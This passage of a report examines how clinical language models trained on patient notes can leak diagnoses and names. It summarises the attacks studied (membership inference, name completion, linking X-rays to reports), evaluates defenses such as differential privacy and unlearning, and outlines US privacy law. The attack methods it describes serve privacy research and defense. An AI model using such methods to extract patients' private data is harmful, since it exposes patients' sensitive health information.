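Suppose someone ran the attack on 10,000 patients from the training data. About 100 would have HIV, and the model would disclose it for about 34 of them. The precision would then depend on the unknown false-alarm rate:

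| False-alarm rate | False disclosures | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 77% |
| 1% | 99 | 26% |
| 3.3% | 327 | 9% |

An attacker with the reported precision of 100% could therefore be almost always right or usually wrong. The same method gives a precision of about 83% for abortion, which appeared in the records of about 8% of the training patients, but that estimate depends on a single false alarm.

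These figures apply to someone searching through a whole practice, such as a thief with a stolen billing file. An attacker interested in one person often starts with a suspicion. If the attacker already thinks the patient has a 50% chance of having HIV, a disclosure from the model would raise that to about 91%, even at the highest false-alarm rate in the table. At that rate, the model would disclose HIV for 34% of patients who have it and 3.3% of those who don't.

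Results also varied widely across the six diagnoses. For depression, the AUROC with appointment details was 0.58, with an uncertainty range that included chance. Depression may be harder to link to one patient because it is common and many notes mention it in template text.

The team used GPT-5 to classify whether each output attributed the diagnosis to the patient. A person checked 300 of these classifications and found that 19 of the 51 positives were wrong, mostly because GPT-5 had based them on symptoms alone. The team then reviewed all 1,084 outputs marked positive on symptoms alone and reversed 890 of those classifications. The published results include these corrections. Without them, the results would have greatly overstated how much the tested model disclosed.

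Ronaghi and colleagues trained the model for three passes over the notes and tested it after the last. On notes from patients outside the training data, the prediction penalty was lowest after the first pass (0.409) and rose to 0.447 by the third. On the training notes, it fell from 0.192 to 0.112. A developer who wanted the best predictions for new patients would have stopped after one pass, and the model would probably have leaked less. Even after one pass, though, it predicted the training notes much better than the others.

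The notes still contained names, birth dates and visit dates, so the model could learn to associate them with the text that followed. If software had removed these identifiers, real appointment details would have little connection to what the model had learned, except where the software missed some. The result therefore applies most directly to models trained on raw notes, such as Lang1.

The team tested the model straight after continued pretraining. Developers usually go on to train a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This later training could stop the model from continuing a patient's note, but it could also make the model more willing to answer a direct question about the patient. The Yale tests on Meditron suggest that later training might not erase the notes from the model.

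Ronaghi and colleagues present their figures as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate for clinical models in general. They also deliberately made the leak more serious by training only on data from patients with something sensitive to disclose.

### Filling in the missing names

If a hospital releases scrubbed notes and also a model trained on the originals, an attacker can use the model to fill in the missing names from the text around them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this at a university hospital in Munich. They fine-tuned small models on 26,306 German discharge summaries from the orthopedics department, training them to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary. Then they gave each model the 50 tokens just before a name and checked whether its most likely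 continuation was that name.

The models rarely completed a name correctly, although the summaries contained about 30,000 marked names. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one after. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, went from 13 to 8, and Gemma 3, with 12 billion, went from 51 to 40. The models had not seen these records before fine-tuning, so their correct completions at that stage probably came from guessing common names or copying names that appeared earlier in the passage.

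Adding the name's first letter to the prompt helped, but not consistently. The 1-billion-parameter Llama went from 25 correct completions before fine-tuning to 91 after, though each set included only 15 different names. The 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 83 to 48.

Szep and colleagues also counted every output that matched any name in the data set, even if it was the wrong name. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama produced 5,469 matches, up from 1,781, but only 310 different names, down from 1,002. It had apparently learned a small set of names that fit the department's summaries and repeated them. These could include doctors, who sign many summaries, as well as patients. How often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the smallest Llama produced it.

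The extraction rate may be low because the models were trained to generate only the follow-up plan. Names appeared only in the input, so training didn't reward predicting them. In continued pretraining, a model is trained to predict every token, including those in names. The Yale team's model did reproduce names, but the prompts were up to 500 tokens long and the count included any name in the output.

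The fine-tuned models retained more than these outputs show. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Llama gave much higher probabilities to the correct names, even where another continuation was more likely. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities could use them to choose between candidate names, especially with a list of the hospital's patients.

### Leak or sound inference in coded records

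Models trained on coded records don't produce names or sentences, so extraction means inferring a patient's sensitive conditions from their output. In tests on EHRMamba2, Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged a patient for such a condition if it appeared in more than 30% of the model's continuations of the patient's record.

Given only the patient's age, the model flagged nobody. With more codes, it flagged more people and usually recovered more of the patients who had the condition. This table shows the results for the first 50 codes:

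| Condition | Patients who have it | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

The 89% precision for mental health with only the first ten codes came from just nine flags.

The model is meant to predict likely diagnoses, so a precision of 72% for a condition that 6% of patients have does not by itself show memorization. The result would be alarming if it did come from memorization.

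Tonekaboni and colleagues separate leaks from sound inference in two steps, first checking whether the prompt gives a medical reason for the prediction. For one patient, the model predicted HIV after a lab result showed a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. They treat this as inference, since the result makes HIV more likely. But the decision to order the test may be as strong a clue as the result, because doctors often count these cells in patients with HIV.

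For another patient, the prompt included only the patient's age (48), a history of falls, and an emergency department visit that ended with the patient going home soon afterward. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no clear sign of alcohol abuse in the prompt, so they counted the prediction as a failure and marked it for further testing. The case is less clear than they suggest, because drinking is a common cause of falls at 48 and a doctor might well consider it from the same few facts.

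The second step is to change details that identify the patient and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. EHRMamba2 uses only one demographic fact, the patient's age. Suppose the model predicts alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a certain record. If it makes the same prediction when the age is changed to 46 or 51, it is probably using a general pattern; otherwise, it has probably memorized that patient's record.

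In the two examples shown in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions held at similar ages. The probability of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, as it would if the model had learned how drinking varies with age.

Changing a patient's age in the prompt can reveal some memorization but can't rule it out, because a model that recognizes the patient from an unusual sequence of codes may make the same prediction at any age. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest changing rare diagnosis codes as well, which would be a harder test, although a rare code may also be a legitimate medical clue. Ronaghi and colleagues avoid this problem with a matched design that tests whether the model does better for patients it has trained on. Their result applies to a group, so a developer would also need to change prompts to check individual patients.

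The other tests on EHRMamba2 found little evidence of leakage. The records it reproduced most closely were short ones full of routine laboratory tests with mostly normal results. It generated rare codes less often than they occur in the data. Classifiers trained on its internal representations predicted sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. A membership attack on 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data found no significant difference between the two groups, even when given 1,024 tokens of each record.

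Patients with a diagnosis or procedure code that occurs only once in the training data are easier to identify, so Tonekaboni and colleagues also prompted the model with just a patient's age and that code. They found two cases concerning, but in both the code (for sedative dependence in one and a mild manic episode in the other) already pointed to the sensitive condition.

These results are encouraging for a small model trained on one hospital's coded data, but they are weaker evidence about Curiosity, which was trained on far more patients.

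### Matching X-rays to reports

A released model can also help an attacker who isn't after its training data. Some medical models learn from images and text together and can score how well a report fits an X-ray. A hospital might publish de-identified chest X-rays but keep the written reports restricted. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether someone who had obtained the reports separately could use a public model to match each report to its image.

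Across eight models and three sets of X-rays, the best model ranked the correct report first for only 0.40% of images. This figure may understate the risk, because an attacker can first narrow the reports to those that match the details published with the image, and then keep only the images for which the best report scores well above the next best.

An attacker who used the patient's sex, five-year age band and the angle of the X-ray typically had 327 possible reports for each image instead of 24,587. Of the 100 matches in which the model was most confident, 68% were correct. An attacker who used the same details without the model, and picked the images with the fewest possible reports, got 25% right. Using the model without the details gave 2%.

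The attack's precision fell to 37% when all 123,100 reports in the collection were candidates, and to 41% when each of the published details had a 5% error rate. Adding the year of the X-ray, which only one of the three data sets gives, raised precision to 99%, but the year narrows the list so much that random guessing on the selected images would already be right 20% of the time.

An attacker who matches published images to reports must already have the reports and their details, and a correct match doesn't by itself give a name. But the reports may contain facts that the hospital chose not to publish with the images. The attack also works on patients whose data the model never trained on, so tests for memorization would not detect it.

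## Safeguards during training and release

After scrubbing identifiers from the notes, developers can reduce what a model learns about each patient by training it on fewer copies of the same text, capping how much any one record can affect it, using synthetic notes, or trying to remove a record's influence after training. They can also restrict who can use the model.

In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared several of these defenses on the same data. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records, each with a name, an address, health problems and drugs. They made another 100 records that each ended with a secret, an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib", and put each of these into the training data between 1 and 64 times. After fine-tuning two general models on the records, they measured how strongly each model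 predicted the secret when given the rest of the record or a question about the patient.

Training with no protection gave the best predictions on new records and leaked the most. Replacing names, addresses and telephone numbers with placeholders gave little protection, because software that looks for identifiers does not remove drug names. The invented drug represents facts like Anna Brandt's drinking, which scrubbing also leaves in the note.

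### Deduplication

The planted secrets generally leaked more when the training data contained more copies of them, and removing duplicates is the simplest defense. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which removing duplicates substantially reduced how much attackers could extract from general models.

Cahoon and colleagues used software called TRACE to remove copied and templated text from clinical notes. If the hospital's record system has logged which earlier notes and templates a clinician drew on, TRACE compares each source with the finished note and marks every matching stretch of at least 50 characters. It also searches all the notes for repeated sentences and paragraphs of at least 50 characters. It treats text that appears in more than five patients' notes as a template and deletes it.

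Removing duplicated text seems to lose little of clinical value. Two physicians reviewed samples of the deleted template text and judged between 0.3% and 6.6% of the characters to be a clinician's own writing. A classifier that predicted readmission at Stanford had an AUROC of 0.803 on the shortened notes and 0.802 on the originals. Removing duplicates is also one of the few privacy measures that saves money, because shorter notes cost less to process.

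Cahoon and colleagues designed TRACE to cut costs, and they tested accuracy rather than leakage. The first copy of Anna Brandt's history stays in the data, as does every version her doctor retyped in new words. Where a hospital has no logs, as with MIMIC, the software matches only sentences and paragraphs that are identical apart from spacing and capital letters, so a sentence changed from "attacks now monthly" to "attacks now weekly" no longer matches. Shilov and colleagues found that near-copies of this kind strengthen memorization more than half as much as exact ones.

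### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a trained model does. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition, which in words is:

> Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

Here D is a training set, D′ is the same set with one record added or removed, and S is any collection of models that training might produce. Training involves chance, so each set could lead to many models. If ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are both zero, the extra record makes no difference. At ε = 1, it can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 6, at most about 400 times as likely. Delta is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit.

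If an attacker thinks there is an even chance that Anna Brandt's record was in the training data, then, leaving δ aside, no analysis of the model can raise that estimate above 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 or 99.8% at ε = 6. The limit holds for every attack, including future ones, even if the attacker has the weights.

The usual way to train a model under this limit is called DP-SGD. Each training step goes as follows:

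1. The program picks a random batch of records. For each record separately, it computes the change in the weights that would predict that record better, known as its gradient.
2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise scaled to the limit, and divides by the size of the batch.
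4. It updates the weights with the result.

A very unusual record tends to have a large gradient, so clipping reduces its influence most, and the noise hides what is left. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of records share because their gradients point the same way.

### Protection per note or per patient

The definition protects one "record", and the developer decides what counts as one. Many developers count each piece of text, but a patient usually has several notes. Chua and colleagues give a simple formula for this case. If training protects each note at ε and δ, then a patient with *k* notes has protection of only

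> *k*ε and δ × (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The family practice patients whose data Ronaghi and colleagues used had about 14 notes each. If a developer trained on those notes with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per note, ε for a patient with 14 notes would be 14, and the attacker's 73% would rise to 99.9999%. The formula also multiplies δ by about 700,000, which brings it to 7. Since δ is added to a probability, a value of 1 or more rules out nothing, so the patient has no guarantee. A patient with one note keeps the full protection, so protection is weakest for the sickest patients, who have the most notes.

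This is a worst-case calculation, and Chua and colleagues note that tighter formulas exist for DP-SGD. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a model trained at ε = 8 per record resisted the two attacks they tried even when a secret had 64 copies, for which the simple formula gives an ε of 512. But that result doesn't cover other attacks, and the reason to use differential privacy is to resist any attack.

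Developers can instead make the patient the unit of protection. In one version, the program samples patients rather than notes, averages the gradients of several notes from each patient, and clips the average. In another, the developer caps the number of notes per patient and adds enough noise to protect all of a patient's notes together.

Chua and colleagues tested both versions on emails from the company Enron, an average of about 13 per sender. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With a cap of ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. This kind of protection covers only a patient's own chart. If the chart of Anna Brandt's former husband mentions her drinking, that counts as his data.

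### What differential privacy costs

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) measured how much differential privacy reduces performance on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. In their distillation method, two larger models learn from the real notes under differential privacy. One then writes artificial notes and the other scores them for each code. The small model trains only on that output, so it has the same privacy guarantee as the larger models. The private results below are for ε = 6 per summary, the loosest privacy setting they tried.

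| Training method | F1 | Membership attack AUROC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.52 | 0.57 | 3 hours |
| Distillation | 0.33 | 0.50 | 38–49 hours |
| DP-SGD on the small model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5–10 hours |
| Artificial notes from a private generator | 0.22 | 0.50 | 14–15 hours |

The unprotected model may leak more than the attack's score of 0.57 suggests, because Dufour and Duncan's attack didn't compare it with a second model, a step that made attacks on clinical BERT much stronger. The loss of accuracy looks large for a drop from 0.57 to 0.50, but that drop may understate how much private training reduces leakage. The guarantee on the private models doesn't depend on the attack, though it is weaker for patients with several admissions.

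*VaultGemma* (2025) reports a much larger test, in which a team at Google trained a general model with 1 billion parameters from scratch under differential privacy. The team prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. The model answered 11% of the questions in a trivia benchmark correctly, compared with 40% for a recent non-private model of the same size and 6% for the slightly larger GPT-2 from 2019. The team estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as those ordinary training produced roughly five years earlier.

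The unit of protection matters here too. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The family practice patients had about 37,000 tokens of notes each, or about 36 such sequences, so the same training would give a typical patient an ε of about 72 if ε is simply multiplied by the number of sequences.

Private training can also make a model generate more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a general model on Wikipedia articles, including some on AI topics too recent to have been in its original training data, and had it write articles on the same subjects. For the AI topics, an automatic checker rated 37.7% of the model's claims correct without private training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant.

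Human raters saw a larger gap. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the claims from the ordinary model and 32% of those from the private one at ε = 16. The noise added in private training spreads the model's probability over more tokens, so wrong ones come out more often. Private models also learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data.

Each training stage that uses patient data adds to the total ε. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) fine-tuned a medical chatbot on conversations between doctors and patients, trained a second model to score answers, and used the scores to improve the chatbot. All three stages used the conversations, so at ε = 2 each, the total would be 6. If a hospital continues a model's pretraining on raw notes without adding noise and then fine-tunes it with differential privacy, it has protected only the fine-tuning examples.

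### Synthetic notes

A developer can also train a model on synthetic notes written by another model, but that generator has usually learned from real notes and may copy from them. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* describes a 2025 test in which researchers planted five secrets, containing details such as names, addresses and dates of birth, in a generator's training data and repeated each 100 times. Without differential privacy, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes. Most facts in a chart are repeated far less often, and five secrets are too few to estimate a rate, but the test shows that synthetic notes can contain identifiers from the generator's training data.

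Synthetic notes can leak information about their source notes without copying them, as Sarkar and colleagues' membership attack on notes written by GPT-3.5 showed. *LusoClin* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic notes in European Portuguese, concludes that they pose no privacy risk because they differ enough from real notes and the source notes had already been professionally de-identified. That conclusion is too strong, since the notes in Sarkar and colleagues' test were also new text generated from de-identified notes.

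In a related approach, Zhao and colleagues had a language model rewrite every training record. Plain paraphrasing left the secret drug in the records. Of the methods they compared, telling the model to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible fictional one gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy. GPT-5.5, the strongest rewriter, protected the secrets best, but a hospital would have to send its notes to an outside company to use it.

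In one of their examples, the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay listed an invented drug, Mabsartinib, and rewriting replaced it with imatinib, a real leukemia drug. A model trained on many records altered this way would learn false associations. A real rare disease is harder to handle than an invented drug name because, as with Anna Brandt, the detail most likely to identify the patient is also the most useful one to a medical model.

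Reading the rewritten records is a poor way to judge their usefulness. When a language model graded them, its privacy scores closely matched the leakage measured after training (a correlation of 0.89), but records it scored higher for quality tended to produce worse models (a correlation of −0.64).

Training the generator with differential privacy extends the privacy guarantee to everything it generates. In Dufour and Duncan's comparison, this was the least accurate option at ε = 4 and 6, and loosening the privacy limit barely helped. They attribute this to the loss of much of the clinical detail in the generated notes.

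### Unlearning

A patient may ask a hospital to remove a record after training, and retraining a large model for each request would cost too much. Unlearning methods instead adjust the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the record. One common method runs training in reverse on that record, increasing the model's prediction error on it, while continuing ordinary training on the other data.

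*AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods for making a model forget patients. The study trained Llama 3 on 8,820 patient descriptions from published case reports and on questions about them, then tried to remove a random 5% to 25% of the patients. It scored forgetting and remaining usefulness from 0 to 1. Two methods kept the model useful but scored below 0.15 for forgetting. Another scored above 0.9 for forgetting, but only because the model kept repeating the same tokens. The fourth, the reverse-training method above, worked for up to 15% of patients but severely damaged the model at 20%.

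The smallest removal in this test covered about 440 patients, whereas a real request usually concerns one. The methods also tended to suppress answers only to the particular questions used for unlearning, so other questions could still draw out facts about the same patient. When Davoudi and colleagues removed only patients with one type of disease, such as cancer, the two methods that made the model forget the most also worsened its answers about the remaining patients.

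Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, found a similar trade-off between forgetting and usefulness when they removed MIMIC-III records from models that predict diagnoses. Most patients in MIMIC-III have several conditions, so removing one patient with diabetes and heart disease can disturb a link between the two that the model needs for other patients.

Someone who has the weights may be able to undo the removal. Tests on general models disagree about which techniques work:

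- **Further training.** In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut one model's score on the removed material from 78.9 to zero, and further training restored it to 78.2. Compressing the model and changing the prompts recovered almost nothing.
- **Compression.** *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) cites earlier work in which storing the weights at lower precision was enough to bring back forgotten text. Its own method resisted this for books, but on news articles the measure of word-for-word recall rose from 1.1 to 5.8.
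- **Reading the internals.** According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), choosing each output token with the help of the model's internals recovered far more private information than compression did.

For a hospital that retrains its model regularly, it is more reliable to delete the patient's records from the training data before training the next version, then withdraw the old one. The hospital can't withdraw the old version once outsiders have copies of its weights.

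### Output filters and refusal training

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. One kind blocks any long run of words that matches the training text. It would stop a model from reproducing a page of Anna Brandt's chart but not from giving her name and diagnosis. A filter strict enough to catch such short matches would also block ordinary medical phrases. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that information can still be recovered even when a system prevents exact copying. This kind of filter also needs a searchable copy of the training notes wherever the model runs, which thieves could steal.

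The other kind of filter searches the output for identifiers with the same sort of software that scrubs notes, and it misses the same kinds of identifiers, as the Yale team's manual check showed. A hospital's filter also can't block all names, because a doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's chart expects to see the patient's name. It has to distinguish names that came from the chart in the prompt from names that came from the model's training.

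Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline requests for private information. It changes the weights, but it may leave memorized information in place and only make the model less likely to output it. Meditron kept most of its memorized passages through later fine-tuning, although that training was not meant to suppress them.

Both defenses depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter, which is a separate program. Refusals are trained into the weights, but someone with a copy can train the model further, as in the test that restored unlearned material, or skip the conversation and read the probability the model gives each candidate diagnosis.

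### Controlled access

A secure environment lets approved people work with clinical notes without taking them out. Ronaghi and colleagues did all their work in such an environment. No clinical text left the system, and a secure version of GPT-5, approved for patient data, graded the outputs. This keeps unapproved people from reading the notes. It protects patients from attacks on the model only if the weights also stay inside, but then other hospitals cannot use the model.

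Insiders, such as clerks who see patients' appointment details and might have access to a hospital's own model, also remain a risk. Hospitals could log and review questions to the model, much as they audit who opens a patient's chart, and limit access to staff who are already allowed to see the records it was trained on.

Developers can share a model without making it public by releasing the weights under the same conditions as the data. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, asks researchers to treat models trained on its restricted data as sensitive and to share them through PhysioNet under the original agreement. Me-LLaMA, whose training data included MIMIC notes, is available on those terms. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health set a stricter rule for generative models trained on its controlled-access human genomic data. Researchers may not share such models outside the approved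 project or keep them after it ends.

These conditions bind only the people who accept them. They let a hospital or data provider hold those people responsible, but they don't stop a recipient from running an extraction attack in private, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. Countries differ on whether the law treats a trained model as patient data.

### Which attacks remain

| Defense | Attacks it makes harder | Attacks it leaves open |
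|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Extraction of text that a chart repeats | Extraction of distinctive details that appear once; membership inference |
| Differential privacy with a low ε per patient | Extraction and membership inference, even with the weights | Reading the notes; facts recorded in relatives' charts |
| Synthetic notes without differential privacy | Reading or extracting the original wording | Membership inference on the source notes; extraction of details the generator copied |
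| Unlearning | The questions used for the removal | Other questions; recovery by someone with the weights |
| Filters and refusals | Recitation of long passages through a hosted service | Paraphrases and short disclosures; any attack with the weights |
| Notes and weights kept in a secure environment | Attacks by outsiders | Misuse by staff; theft of the weights |

Differential privacy is the only safeguard that limits what an attacker can learn from public weights whatever the attack, and it does so only with a low ε that covers all of a patient's records. Clinical results so far show a large loss of accuracy even with the weaker per-note guarantee. A hospital that keeps its weights private can accept weaker protection in training, because its main risks are then its own staff and a breach.

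None of the training methods stops a model from inferring a patient's condition from valid medical patterns, or stops someone from using a released model to match X-rays to stolen reports. Hospitals can prevent the matching only by protecting the reports and limiting the details they publish with the images.

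## The law in the United States

A US hospital can usually train a model on its patients' notes, or let a company do so, without asking the patients. The main federal law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, and it applies to insurers, billing clearinghouses, health care providers that bill electronically, and the vendors that handle records for any of them. These organizations need a patient's signed authorization to use or disclose protected health information (PHI) unless the rule makes an exception for the purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), the exceptions include treatment, payment, "health care operations" and 12 public purposes, including research.

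The exceptions don't mention training a model. A hospital has to justify it as research or operations, or change the notes until they no longer count as PHI. It has five main ways to do this:

| Route | Who decides | What the hospital must remove | Can it sell the notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | The hospital | All 18 categories of identifier | Yes |
| Expert Determination | An expert the hospital chooses | Whatever the expert thinks necessary | Yes |
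| Limited data set | The hospital, under an agreement with the recipient | 16 kinds of direct identifier, but not dates or towns | No |
| Waiver | An ethics or privacy board | Nothing, if the study needs it all | No |
| Health care operations | The hospital | Nothing, if the task needs it all | No |

Under HIPAA, a hospital needs each patient's authorization to sell protected health information (PHI). A sale includes exchanging PHI for benefits other than money. A hospital that shares PHI for research may still charge what it costs to prepare and send the data without the exchange counting as a sale.

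### De-identified notes

Once a hospital has de-identified its notes, they are no longer protected health information (PHI), and the Privacy Rule doesn't restrict what the hospital does with them. HHS acknowledges that a small risk of identification remains. If the hospital or its vendor identified the patient in a note, the note would become PHI again. A technology company that bought the notes and identified a patient would usually be outside HIPAA, so only its contract or a state law would restrict it.

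Under Safe Harbor, the hospital doesn't need anyone's approval. HHS says that knowing about published re-identification studies doesn't amount to actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone, so a hospital that knows about the New York University attack can still rely on Safe Harbor.

Safe Harbor allows no missed identifiers, whether in free text or database fields. A tool with 96% recall would leave about two identifiers in each of the Texas Children's notes. Read literally, the rule means that almost any large collection of long notes scrubbed only by software would fail Safe Harbor. A hospital that wants to share notes in bulk therefore has a strong reason to use Expert Determination, which tolerates some error.

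### The "very small" risk

In an Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that there is only a "very small" risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert needs no particular degree. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS can ask to see the documentation, but the hospital doesn't have to file it with anyone.

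HHS gives no number for "very small". It suggests that experts consider whether a detail stays the same over time, whether an outside source lists it next to people's names, and how far it singles people out. It is easier to identify someone from a birth date, which never changes and appears in many public records, than from a blood sugar reading, which changes from day to day and rarely appears in them. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the zip code single out about 0.04% of Americans, while the full birth date, sex and five-digit zip code single out more than half.

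Whether notes count as de-identified also depends on who receives them and what other data the recipient can look up. HHS notes that voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same records could be easier to re-identify in North Carolina. Notes that qualify when shared with a university laboratory might not qualify when shared with a company that already holds detailed data on millions of people.

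This flexibility makes it hard to say whether an expert's judgment is wrong. The best New York University attack identified 0.34% of patients in scrubbed notes. One expert could call that risk very small, while another could object that the rate would be much higher for a small clinic. The hospital chooses the expert and may prefer one who calls the risk very small.

Some experts put an expiry date on their certificates because computers and public data sources improve. After that date, the hospital needs a new assessment before it releases more data. It doesn't have to recall data it has already released, and a developer who trained on the older notes can keep the model.

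### Limited data sets

To make a limited data set, a hospital removes direct identifiers such as names, street addresses, telephone numbers and record numbers, but may keep dates, ages, towns and zip codes. Anna Brandt's note would lose her name and record number but would keep Little Ashby and 12 March, along with everything Safe Harbor allows. Keeping the dates makes the notes more useful for training.

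The recipient must sign a data use agreement, promising to use the data only for stated purposes and not to identify or contact patients. Those purposes must be research, public health or health care operations. HIPAA doesn't require a board to review the arrangement. The notes are still PHI, so the hospital cannot sell them.

### Waivers

An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people, can waive the need for patients' authorization. So can a privacy board, which a hospital may set up to consider privacy alone. The board must find that:

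- the risk to privacy is minimal, given the researchers' plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and their written promise not to reuse the data
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver
- they could not practicably do it without the PHI

Researchers can easily argue that they could not get consent from all 11.7 million patients whose notes went into Lang1. It is harder to show that they need protected health information (PHI), because they would not need the original notes if scrubbed ones trained an equally good model. The plan to destroy identifiers is also a problem for a model trained on raw notes, because the model can still contain some of the names after the researchers delete the files.

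A board can approve disclosure of PHI to a company that HIPAA doesn't regulate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Privacy Rule generally stops applying to the PHI once the company receives it. Patients then depend on the board's conditions and the contract for protection. If a patient asks the hospital for a list of its disclosures, the hospital must include those made under a waiver, but not limited data sets or disclosures for operations.

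### Health care operations

Health care operations include quality improvement, staff training and business planning. A hospital that trains a model to predict its own readmissions can argue that this is quality improvement. It can then use identifiable notes without a board's approval, though it should use no more PHI than the task requires.

A quality study counts as research rather than operations if its main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge, and the hospital then needs a waiver or another legal basis for research. This distinction is hard to apply to a foundation model, which a hospital may build for its own wards and also describe in a journal. It is also hard to show that a task requires every note the hospital has when the developers haven't yet decided what the tasks are.

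Hospitals can't easily pool identifiable notes under HIPAA's provision for health care operations. One hospital may disclose protected health information for another's quality assessment and improvement only if both have, or have had, a relationship with the patient.

### What vendors may do

Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles PHI for a hospital is a business associate and must sign a contract with the hospital that sets out how it may use the records. The vendor may use them for the work the hospital hired it to do, which could include training a model for that hospital. The contract may also allow the vendor to combine several hospitals' records for analyses that serve those hospitals' operations, and to use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". Neither provision clearly covers training a product that the vendor sells to other customers.

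De-identifying a hospital's records is a safer route for the vendor, but HHS says the vendor may do so only if the contract authorizes it. HIPAA no longer covers the de-identified notes, so the vendor can train its own products on them or sell them. Whether years of notes go into a commercial model can therefore depend on one clause in a software contract, and patients have no right under HIPAA to see that contract.

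### The Common Rule

The Common Rule, the set of federal regulations on research with people, applies to research that federal agencies fund or conduct, and many universities follow it more widely. It covers a study of existing records only if the researcher uses identifiable information about living people, meaning that the researcher knows or could readily find out who they are. Training a model on properly de-identified notes therefore doesn't count as human research, and the rule requires neither consent nor an IRB's approval.

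The Common Rule and HIPAA use different tests for whether data are identifiable. Suppose a researcher receives notes without names but with exact visit dates, and has agreed never to ask for the key that links the notes to patients. The notes are still PHI under HIPAA because of the dates, but the Common Rule may not apply because the researcher may have no ready way to identify anyone.

The Common Rule often exempts even identifiable notes. Since its last major revision, researchers can reuse identifiable health information without meeting its consent requirements if HIPAA already regulates the use as research or health care operations. In those cases, a board may consider the patients' interests only when deciding whether to grant a HIPAA waiver, and a project that counts as operations doesn't need a waiver. Where the Common Rule does apply, an IRB can waive consent on conditions much like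 HIPAA's, but must also find that the waiver won't harm the patients' rights and welfare.

The agencies that implement the Common Rule must reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, with advice from experts on re-identification. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the questions before Congress is how the Common Rule and the Privacy Rule together affect AI training.

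### Stricter rules for some records

Federal regulations called Part 2 protect records from substance-use treatment programs that receive federal assistance. A program needs the patient's written consent to disclose these records for health care operations, although one consent can now cover all such future uses. Without consent, it can still de-identify the records by HIPAA's methods or share them with researchers under a waiver. Part 2 would cover the remark about Anna Brandt's drinking if it were in an alcohol treatment program's file, but not in a note from her general clinic.

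HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separate from the main record. With few exceptions, a hospital needs the patient's authorization to use them, so it should leave them out of a training corpus.

State laws can be stricter than HIPAA, as the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020). Before releasing records to outside researchers, a Minnesota hospital must tell patients that it may release their records for research, respect any objection, and make reasonable efforts to get written authorization. Two mailed requests without a reply can satisfy the authorization requirement. A waiver from a review board elsewhere doesn't remove these duties.

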